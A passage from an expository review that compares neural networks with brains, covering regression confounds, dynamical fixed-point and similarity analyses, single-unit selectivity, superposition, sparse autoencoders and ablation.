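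That comparison overstates the effect, because the range includes images and recording sites that Huang and colleagues used for steering. On new images and sites, the range was 0.039, about half the difference between architectures. Even so, a small lead on the leaderboard may depend on which of several equivalent solutions a network happened to learn.

Huang and colleagues also changed a vision transformer's representations so much that, by CKA, the altered network resembled the original less than an untrained network did. The altered network's accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 per cent. This seems to contradict the claim that hard tasks leave few solutions, although a low CKA score need not mean a different computation, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply only to networks without redundant units. Other experiments by Huang and colleagues partly support Yamins and Nayebi. As a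 task gained categories, the weights could be changed in a smaller share of directions without affecting the outputs. That share was large even for the smallest network on the hardest task. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have many interchangeable sets of weights and still need most of its units. Testing this would require removing units or retraining narrower networks.

A network may also score well in regression simply because its activity varies in many independent directions, which gives the regression more patterns to combine. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found in 2024 that networks with more such directions tended to predict activity in the visual cortex better. The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* makes the wider objection.

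The number of units alone does not seem to explain the scores. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found no significant correlation between a layer's size and its score for IT, and only a moderate one for V4, an earlier visual area. But a large layer may vary in only a few directions, so dimensionality could still explain the scores. Yamins and Nayebi argue more convincingly that dimensionality alone would not explain why successive layers match successive brain areas. In some leading Brain-Score models, however, the layer that best matches V2 comes after the one that best matches V4, the reverse of their order in the brain. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the small set of texture images used for V2.

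### Simple explanations of language-model scores

Language experiments are especially prone to confounds because neighbouring sentences share a topic and successive fMRI measurements resemble each other. If a researcher assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random, a test sentence may sit between two training sentences from the same passage. The regression can then predict the brain's response to the test sentence from the responses to its neighbours, without using anything about language.

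In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the three datasets from Schrimpf's language study. With random splits into training and test sets, a simple feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did and accounted for most of the variance they explained. Keeping neighbouring sentences together in either the training or the test set avoids this problem.

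Feghhi and colleagues then examined an fMRI dataset in which people read short passages. Untrained language models had predicted brain activity in this dataset surprisingly well, which some researchers took as evidence that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain. Feghhi and colleagues found that these models explained nothing beyond the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. For trained models, those two features and fixed representations of individual words explained most of the score. Sentence structure and the meanings of words in context explained a little more. Trained models may therefore share some language processing with the brain, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the full score suggests.

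A similar pattern appears when researchers compare language models with the visual cortex. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used RSA to compare fMRI responses to photographs with language models' representations of the captions. The models matched an area at the side of the brain that responds to people and animals. The match was already present in the first layer, and its strength there almost perfectly predicted the strength it reached in later layers (r = 0.97). Differences between the models' scores therefore seem to depend mainly on what each model represents in its first layer, before deeper layers have combined the words into a description of the scene.

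## How does a computation unfold over time?

RSA and most encoding models treat the response to a stimulus as a single pattern. Weighing evidence or holding a plan in memory takes time, however, and part of the computation lies in how the pattern changes. In a space with one axis per unit, the activity at any moment is a point, and over a trial this point traces a path called a trajectory. On the dynamical view, the computation is the rule that governs this movement:

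dx/dt = F(x, u)

Here x is the state (the activity of all the units), u is the input, and dx/dt is the speed and direction in which the state moves.

A fixed point is a state where the speed is zero, so activity stays there as long as the input is constant. It is an attractor if activity that starts nearby moves towards it. Attractors can store memories, because activity returns to them after small disturbances. A continuous row of fixed points, called a line attractor, can store a quantity such as the evidence accumulated so far, because activity can rest anywhere along it. In some computations, activity never settles at a fixed point. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, describes several ways in which populations keep time, including trajectories that have the same shape but take more or less time to complete.

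### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

In a recurrent network, the units feed their outputs back to one another at every time step. Training determines what the network does but not how, and because the researcher knows F exactly, she can search for its fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe the procedure. The researcher runs the trained network on its task and picks many of the states it passes through. Starting from each, she adjusts the state to minimise

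q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖²

which is half the squared speed. It is zero only at a fixed point. The search also finds slow points, where activity drifts too little to matter during the task, and saddles, which attract activity from some directions and repel it in others. Simply running the network until it settles would miss the saddles.

Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ changes approximately as dδ/dt = Jδ. The Jacobian matrix J gives the effect of a small change in each unit's activity on every unit's rate of change. Along an eigenvector of J with a real eigenvalue λ, the displacement is proportional to e^(λt). It decays if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive and persists if λ is zero, which lets the network store it.

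Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has fixed points at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). At each of the first two, both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. Activity that starts near the saddle moves to one attractor or the other, depending on which side it starts on.

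Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs, which requires 2³ = 8 memories. Searching from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the network used a saddle to switch memories, they gradually strengthened an input pulse. The trajectories passed closer to the saddle until one crossed to the new memory.

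The linear approximation is reliable only near the point where it is calculated. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) extends it by fitting nonlinear models on low-dimensional curved surfaces that contain the fixed points and attract nearby activity.

### How monkeys might ignore irrelevant evidence

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) used this analysis to propose a mechanism for the brain. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots and had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which to report, so the same dots could require opposite answers.

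Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined their average responses. After reducing noise with PCA, they used regression to find the directions in state space that corresponded to choice, motion, colour and context.

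Strong irrelevant motion moved prefrontal activity farther along the motion axis than moderate relevant motion did, while barely affecting the choice. The brain therefore does not seem to filter out irrelevant motion before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The motion and choice axes also kept nearly the same directions in the two contexts, so they do not seem to line up only when motion is relevant. The results for colour were similar in one monkey but ambiguous in the other.

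Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Its fixed points formed an approximate line attractor in each context, with an attractor for each choice at the ends. The position along the line stored the evidence. A pulse of motion or colour pushed activity partly along the line and partly to the side, after which activity relaxed back to the line. The place where it landed depended on the context:

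net movement along the line = s·i

Here i is the push from the input, and s is the selection vector, a direction set by the network's recurrent connections and the context. Suppose a motion pulse pushes activity 1 unit along the line and 2 units sideways, so i = (1, 2). If s is (1, 0.5) in the motion context, the net movement along the line is 1 + 1 = 2. If s is (1, −0.5) in the colour context, the net movement is 1 − 1 = 0, because the relaxation cancels the initial push. The motion pulse still enters the network in the colour context, but it doesn't change the final position along the line.

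The network did not fully match the monkeys. The monkeys' neural activity along the motion and colour axes had mostly faded by the time the dots disappeared, whereas the network's lasted as long as the input.

### Different solutions to the same task

A changing selection vector is only one way to solve the task. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024), Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task that used sounds. In some blocks of trials, the rats reported which side played more pulses, and in others they reported whether more pulses were high or low in pitch.

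For relevant evidence to count more, s·i must be larger when the evidence is relevant. If Δ is the difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts and a bar marks their average, then

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

The input can change (the first term), the selection vector can change (the second), or both. Pagan and colleagues divide a change in the input into a direct part along the line attractor and an indirect part at right angles to it. If the line attractor points the same way in both contexts, every solution is a mixture of direct input change, indirect input change and selection vector change.

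They trained 1,000 networks from random starting weights, and most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector. But networks they built with other mixtures also performed the task and reproduced the averaged trajectories seen in the animals. The monkey trajectories were therefore consistent with mechanisms other than the one Mante and colleagues had found in their network. The linearisation used in 2013 also could not have detected changes in the input in that kind of network.

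Responses to individual pulses can distinguish a direct change in the input from the other two changes. With a direct change, activity on the choice axis differs between contexts as soon as a pulse arrives, whereas with the other two the difference builds up gradually. In recordings from seven rats, Pagan and colleagues found that this build-up varied widely, both between rats and between location and pitch in the same rat.

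The speed of the build-up also predicted the rats' choices. If the difference takes time to develop, a pulse just before the decision should have almost the same effect whether or not it is relevant. Rats with a slower build-up showed more of this pattern. The neural and behavioural slopes had the expected negative correlation (−0.73), even though they were measured from different pulses. This is good evidence that the rats differed in mechanism, but the test can't distinguish an indirect input change from a change in the selection vector.

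Monkey data are similarly ambiguous. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two models to prefrontal recordings. One model changed the recurrent dynamics between contexts, the other slightly changed the inputs, and both performed equally well. Training a network is therefore a way to find candidate mechanisms, but an animal may not use the one that training tends to produce.

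### Mouse motor planning after silencing

Disturbing neural activity and watching whether it recovers can reveal more than recording alone. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, ran the mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues use to show how the roles of parts depend on one another. While the mice waited to move, activity in premotor cortex predicted the coming movement. Three explanations were possible: each hemisphere might depend on its own recurrent activity, both might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other.

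Li and colleagues briefly silenced neurons with light. Activity recovered after they silenced one hemisphere but not after they silenced both, so the silenced side must have recovered the plan from the other side. When they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain a plan by itself. These experiments suggest two partly redundant modules that can work alone but normally correct each other.

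This organisation varies between mice. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded both hemispheres at once while silencing one. In many mice, the other hemisphere kept the plan. In others, silencing the left side abolished the plan on the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had felt the stimulus with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. In mice trained with the stimulus on the left, the asymmetry reversed.

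On average, silencing one hemisphere lowered the proportion of correct choices only from 83.9 to 77.3 per cent. Recovery was best when the undisturbed hemisphere had kept the plan during the silencing. That hemisphere has to resist the disturbance and then help the other recover, so the two seem to need both independence and communication. Chen and colleagues propose that the strength of the connection between them depends on current activity, so that a hemisphere can block a corrupted signal from the other side and still send a useful one back.

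### Dynamical similarity analysis

Static similarity measures compare the paths that activity takes. Two systems can take similar paths even if their activity changes over time by different rules, and systems that share a rule can take differently shaped paths. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules themselves.

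It relies on the fact that a nonlinear rule can become linear in suitable variables. If a positive number x is squared at every step, its logarithm simply doubles. DSA does not look for such variables by hand. It combines each measurement with a series of earlier ones, which can also make up for variables that nobody recorded, and reduces the result to r components, v(t). It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next step:

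v(t + 1) ≈ A v(t)

After doing this for both systems, DSA calculates

d = min over C of ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C is a rotation or reflection. Unlike Procrustes distance, which aligns two sets of points, this distance aligns two rules of motion.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on Sussillo and Barak's three-memory task, using four architectures. All the networks had eight attractors arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, whereas DSA gave distances close to zero for all pairs. In another test, each system had either two attractors, a line attractor or a single fixed point, but received inputs chosen to make the systems' average trajectories indistinguishable. DSA could tell them apart because it used individual noisy trials, which show whether activity returns to a point after a small random disturbance, stays where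 the noise pushed it or moves away. Averaging removes these disturbances.

If r is too high, noise enters the comparison, and if it is too low, part of the dynamics is lost. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) sets r automatically from the amount of variation that noise alone would produce. This method correctly found three dimensions in a chaotic three-variable system observed through 128 signals, as long as the noise was moderate. The paper also speeds up the search for C. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that the original DSA does not account for inputs, so two similar systems can appear different if they receive different input.

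### Why DSA can give the wrong answer

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, identify a more basic problem. Two systems follow the same rule in the strict sense, called topological conjugacy, if a one-to-one relabelling h converts one into the other:

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Here f and g are the rules for one time step. Running the first system for one step and then relabelling its state must give the same result as relabelling the state and then running the second system for one step. DSA looks for a rotation between two fitted matrices, but such a rotation need not correspond to any relabelling of states, and a valid relabelling need not produce a rotation.

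DSA can therefore miss a real match. Godara and colleagues took a system that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 0.5 at each step and relabelled its states with a wavy curve. The rule was the same in the new coordinates, but the DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the curve became more pronounced.

False matches are possible too. For example, one system might shift an endless sequence of 0s and 1s by one place at each step, while another does the same with 0s, 1s and 2s. Shifting leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system (all 0s and all 1s) but three in the second, so no relabelling can convert one system into the other. Yet the systems' exact, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions match under the equivalent of a rotation.

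Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA) instead. The researcher specifies a family of possible relabellings. For each one, CSA calculates the matrix P that translates measurements of one system into measurements of the other, then measures the mismatch between PF and GP, where F and G are the fitted matrices for the two systems. The score is the smallest mismatch, divided by the size of P. In the wavy-curve test, the score never exceeded about 0.08.

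CSA had an advantage in these tests because the family it searched always contained the true relabelling. For two brains, or a brain and a network, nobody knows which family to search. The tests also used systems with a single variable. CSA makes the required assumption explicit, but it is not yet a practical replacement for DSA. Conjugacy is also not always the right standard, since two systems can share the dynamics that matter for a task without matching everywhere.

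### What the approach requires, and transformers

State-space analysis works best when a few dimensions capture the relevant activity and the recordings cover them well. Ostrow and colleagues could reduce their networks' activity to ten dimensions because the rest varied very little, though with PCA there is always a risk of discarding low-variance dimensions that matter to the computation. DSA's delay method also needs enough evenly spaced measurements to cover the states the system uses. Combining neurons from separate sessions, as Mante and colleagues did, gives an average path but loses the shared fluctuations that would help to reveal the rule governing how activity changes.

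These methods apply only partly to transformers. One can plot a token's residual stream as a trajectory across layers, but each layer usually has its own weights, so the rule for updating the state changes at every step. A state that one layer leaves unchanged may change in the next, and a single DSA matrix would blend the rules of different layers. During text generation, the whole network applies the same rule for each new token. However, its attention heads can read stored information about earlier tokens, so the full state grows with the text, and each new token is a fresh input. Fixed-point search applies more directly to transformers that run the same block of layers repeatedly, if the text stays the same between repeats.

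## What do single units respond to, and are units the right parts to study?

Most of the methods described so far treat a population of units as a whole. Marr's implementation level concerns the parts that carry out the computation, and single units are the obvious candidates. Researchers usually begin by measuring what each unit responds to.

### Tuning curves

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while they showed the animals bars of light. Many neurons fired strongly for a bar at one angle and hardly at all for a bar at right angles to it. A tuning curve describes this kind of relationship between a property of the stimulus and a unit's response. For orientation, it is often close to a bell curve:

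r(θ) = r_max × e^(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle of the bar, θ₀ is the neuron's preferred angle, r_max is its firing rate at that angle, and σ sets the width of the curve. Suppose a neuron prefers vertical bars (θ₀ = 90°), with r_max = 50 spikes per second and σ = 20°. It fires about 30 times per second for a bar at either 70° or 110°, and a faint vertical bar might produce the same rate. A later neuron could not recover the angle from this neuron's firing rate alone, but it could from the rates of several neurons with different preferred angles.

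Some neurons change their tuning within a fraction of a second. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* describes recordings from face-selective neurons whose responses first followed a general object code, then quickly switched to a face-specific one. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) adds that artificial networks, whose tuning is stable, may therefore not fully model the primate visual system.

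### Finding units by contrast

Functional localisation starts with a function and searches for the parts involved in it. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues compared fMRI responses to faces with responses to other objects, and found a region on the underside of the brain that responded more to faces. It is now known as the fusiform face area. For each voxel, the researcher calculates

t = (average response to faces − average response to objects) / standard error of the difference

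and keeps the voxels above a threshold.

A unit can pass this test by responding only to faces, or by responding to everything, with a slightly but reliably stronger response to faces. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) point out that infinitely many response patterns qualify as "face-selective", and that the label encourages researchers to assume that all such units work alike.

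### Cells that respond to one person

Some neurons in the human brain are highly selective. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. A face and a written name look almost nothing alike, so the neuron's response must have depended on who she was. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

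These cells resemble the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues doubted that each cell stood for a single person or thing. If someone knew 10,000 people and things, each cell responded to exactly one of them, and the experimenter showed 100 of them, only about 1 per cent of the cells should respond to at least one picture. In the experiment, 132 of 993 recorded units did, or about 13 per cent. The experimenters chose some pictures because the patients were likely to know them, which raises the figure, but it is still more likely that each cell responds to several things, most of which were not tested.

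Artificial networks have highly selective units too. He and colleagues mention one that tracks whether a text is positive or negative and another that detects aeroplanes. But most units in both brains and networks are much harder to label.

### A language network in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a brain localiser to language models. Neuroscientists use this localiser to identify the human language network by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. Each number in a layer's output is a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for non-words,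 and selected the top 0.125 to 1 per cent, which is 164 to 1,311 units in this example.

Silencing the top 0.125 per cent of units lowered ten models' scores on three sets of language tests by an average of 0.8 standard deviations. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Silencing the top 1 per cent made five models produce gibberish when they would normally complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". When randomly chosen units were silenced instead, four of the models still gave the usual ending and the fifth replaced "dog" with "lamb". Like the human language network, the selected units responded most to sentences and much less to arithmetic or computer code.

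The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Silencing the selected units had the expected specific effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference. They tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters, used one benchmark for each ability, and always silenced 1 per cent of units.

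The comparison with the brain is also limited. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people, but a language model without its language units fails every task, because every task reaches it as text. The experiment therefore shows that these units matter for language, but not that they are used only for language.

A different set of units might do equally well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes repeating the selection on resampled data and dividing the number of units that two selections share by the number that appear in either. The paper treats a result below 0.7 as a warning sign. If two selections of 100 units share 80, the result is 80/120 = 0.67, just below that threshold. Another warning sign is that more than about 30 per cent of the selected units have a correlation above 0.7 with a unit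 outside the set. The choice between a selected unit and its match may then be arbitrary.

### Selective units and important units

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on its most selective units. They measured class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. Averages of 9 and 1, for example, give 0.8. When they silenced units in image classifiers, selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) even found that accuracy rose slightly after the deletion of a selective unit and fell after the deletion of non-selective ones, although networks with both kinds did best.

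These experiments measured accuracy over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one. If silencing a unit affects only one class out of 1,000, lowering accuracy on it from 80 per cent to zero, overall accuracy falls by just 0.08 percentage points. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) recounts that Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured each class separately and found that a few units dominated the accuracy of particular classes.

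David Bau and colleagues found the same in 2020 with a network that recognises scenes. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountain tops, houses and trees. The intact network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy. Removing those four units lowered this to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the 20 units barely changed accuracy across all scenes.

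Later studies of whole groups of selective units support the same conclusion. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied networks that learn by contrasting unlabelled images with one another. Removing the units selective for different categories caused selective and separable impairments in recognition. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), artificially driving 15 per cent of a model's face-selective units made it report faces for nearly every image. A unit's selectivity can therefore be a good guide to its importance for its preferred category, though it is a poor guide to its importance for a whole task.

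Researchers have also asked whether selective units in networks resemble those in brains. Dipani and Ratan Murty applied a standard fMRI localiser to 35 trained image networks and 20 untrained ones. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of five other kinds of image, with t above 7 in each comparison. Trained networks reliably had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, but no untrained network had units that met the criterion for all three.

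But the trained units' responses to individual photographs did not match the brain's very closely. In the fusiform face area, average responses to 515 photographs were nearly identical from person to person, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the best network's face-selective units and this brain area was 0.32 lower. The units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and using a different localiser identified very different units. In the brain's scene area, responses dropped sharply when a scene contained people, while scene-selective units in networks were much less affected.

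Dipani and Ratan Murty also fitted encoding models with and without the network's face-selective units. Removing these units barely affected predictions of brain activity, and using only them made predictions much worse. The information that predicts activity in the brain's face area is therefore spread widely across the network's units. The test does not show whether the network needs its face-selective units to recognise faces, the question Prince and colleagues addressed.

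### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Many units respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity and tend to see it as an advantage, while interpretability researchers call it polysemanticity and see it as an obstacle.

The best-known evidence from brains comes from Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of picture, position and task, and these responses were not just the sum of a response to each. Task information could be decoded even without the individually selective neurons.

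Such combinations make it easier for later neurons to use the information. Recall the two units a and b that are each on (1) or off (0), with a picture showing an animal exactly when both are in the same state. No weighted sum of a and b can separate animals from other pictures. Now add a third unit that is on only when both of the others are on, so its activation is ab. Then

1 − a − b + 2ab

equals 1 when a and b match and 0 when they differ. One weighted sum is now enough. A population with many different combinations allows downstream neurons to learn many different rules without any change to the population itself. In Rigotti's data, the responses spanned fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, even though the identity of the pictures could still be decoded. This suggests that the combinations are useful for the task, although the evidence is correlational.

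Interpretability researchers have a different explanation for units with several meanings. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For instance, two units can hold three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the features exactly as 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half the correct strength for the two that are present. Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at once. The first unit responds to all three features,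 so its activation alone does not show which is present.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that silencing a unit with several meanings disturbs every feature it helps to represent, so the experimenter can't attribute the effect to any one of them.

The two accounts overlap but are not equivalent. Superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions, whereas the combinations that Rigotti studied increase the number of dimensions available for a few task variables. A unit that responds to both "blue" and "square" might be shared by two separate features, or it might compute "blue square". Measuring its tuning curve for colour alone or shape alone would not distinguish these possibilities, but testing all combinations of colour and shape might.

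### How sparse autoencoders split up an activation

If features are directions rather than units, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a dictionary with more features than the layer has units. Its encoder converts an activation x into a list of feature strengths h, and its decoder adds up the features to give a reconstruction x̂:

h = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

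x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

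Suppose a layer has two units, and the dictionary has three features: French text along (1, 0), questions along (0.6, 0.8) and numbers along (0, 1). The activation for a French question is (2.2, 1.6). It can be split into two features in two ways:

- 1 × French + 2 × question = (1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 1.6)
- 2.2 × French + 1.6 × number = (2.2, 0) + (0, 1.6) = (2.2, 1.6)

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. The total strength is 3 for the first and 3.8 for the second, so training favours the first. In this example, the first is also the right description of the text. But the penalty depends only on total strength, and the description with the lowest total need not be the one the network uses.

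### No single dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether these features could be a network's basic parts in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They reasoned that basic parts should form a unique and complete list and not break down into smaller parts.

To test completeness, they added features one at a time from an autoencoder with 1,536 features to one with 768, both trained on the language model GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features, 657 pointed in a direction unlike any in the smaller autoencoder, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these features usually improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so it had been missing something. The other features tended to make reconstruction worse because they duplicated information that was already there.

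To find out whether features could be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It represented each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The combinations explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

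The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries contain compound features. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing a blue square with both features takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature, also with a direction of length 1, takes a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. A large enough dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by merging features, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. A compound feature might also reflect a combination that the network itself computes, as Rigotti's neurons seem to do, and the autoencoder's training does not distinguish the two cases.

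Dictionaries also differ when only the random starting point of training changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared between random starts. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

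### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear when only the random start changes. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. A feature counted as reappearing if another autoencoder had one in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Most features appeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower figure, but they studied a larger model with a much larger dictionary.

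Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and, because unstable features are active less often, four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable features affected both the reconstruction and the model's predictions of the next word much less. Unstable features mostly responded to details such as punctuation and word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

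The unstable features from different autoencoders still occupied similar regions of activation space. Two autoencoders could learn the same plane but different directions within it, because any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point on it. The similarity between regions is good evidence that the unstable features are not pure noise, but some overlap would occur by chance because the shared region is large. Its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features.

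Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the most stable features. After brief further training, these autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Researchers can therefore make dictionaries more reproducible, but a feature could appear in every dictionary because the training method favours it, even if the network does not use it as a unit.

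### Plausible features in random networks

Researchers often judge features by asking a language model to describe what activates them and then testing how well the description predicts new activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features with plausible descriptions. Such a transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the input words, so a feature can respond to a particular word without any learned computation. A good description is therefore evidence about what activates a feature but not about what the network has learned. Running the same analysis on an untrained network, as Dipani and Ratan Murty did with their localiser, gives a useful baseline.

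### What the features are useful for

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on sparse autoencoders and said it would give them lower priority. One test was detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Linear probes on the original activations worked very well, even on kinds of message absent from their training data, but probes on autoencoder features did worse on those kinds. If the features were the concepts the model uses, one would expect them to make this task easier, or at least no harder.

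Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied in a 2025 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that the disappointing results come from tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for and can label examples. A probe is the natural tool for such tasks, but researchers can't use one to discover a concept that nobody has thought of. Leask and colleagues also defend sparse autoencoders as practical tools and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

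This defence is reasonable, but using it means giving up the claim that the features are the network's basic parts. It also needs evidence that the discoveries help. In the tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did not help AI agents predict the effects of changes to a prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders and brain data

He and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists could use sparse autoencoders to separate the features in mixed neural responses. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) takes a less direct approach, using brain regions in individual people to select autoencoder units from an image model, then showing the images that activate those units most. The images suggest what a region might respond to, but the features come from the model, so they can miss anything the brain represents that the model doesn't.

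Training an autoencoder directly on brain recordings is harder because there is far less data. Leask and colleagues used activations from 300 million tokens for each of their GPT-2 autoencoders, whereas a person in a large fMRI study sees about 10,000 different photographs.

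## What does removing a part show?

Researchers use lesions, called ablations in artificial networks, to test whether a system needs a part, which measuring the part's responses does not show. If a behaviour fails after the part is removed, it depended on that part under the conditions of the test. To conclude that the part performs the lost function, researchers must also assume that the rest of the system still works as before, which is often false.

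### Lesions in brains and ablations in networks

The oldest evidence comes from people with brain damage. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so researchers cannot choose the site, and neighbouring areas are often damaged together. Surgery on animals lets researchers choose the site, but the damage is permanent, and the animal may learn to do the task in another way as it recovers. Temporary silencing gives the animal less time to adapt. Experimenters inject a drug such as muscimol, which suppresses nearby neurons, or use light to control genetically altered ones. They can then test the same animal with the part active and with it silenced, but they have to assume that suddenly silencing it doesn't disrupt other areas.

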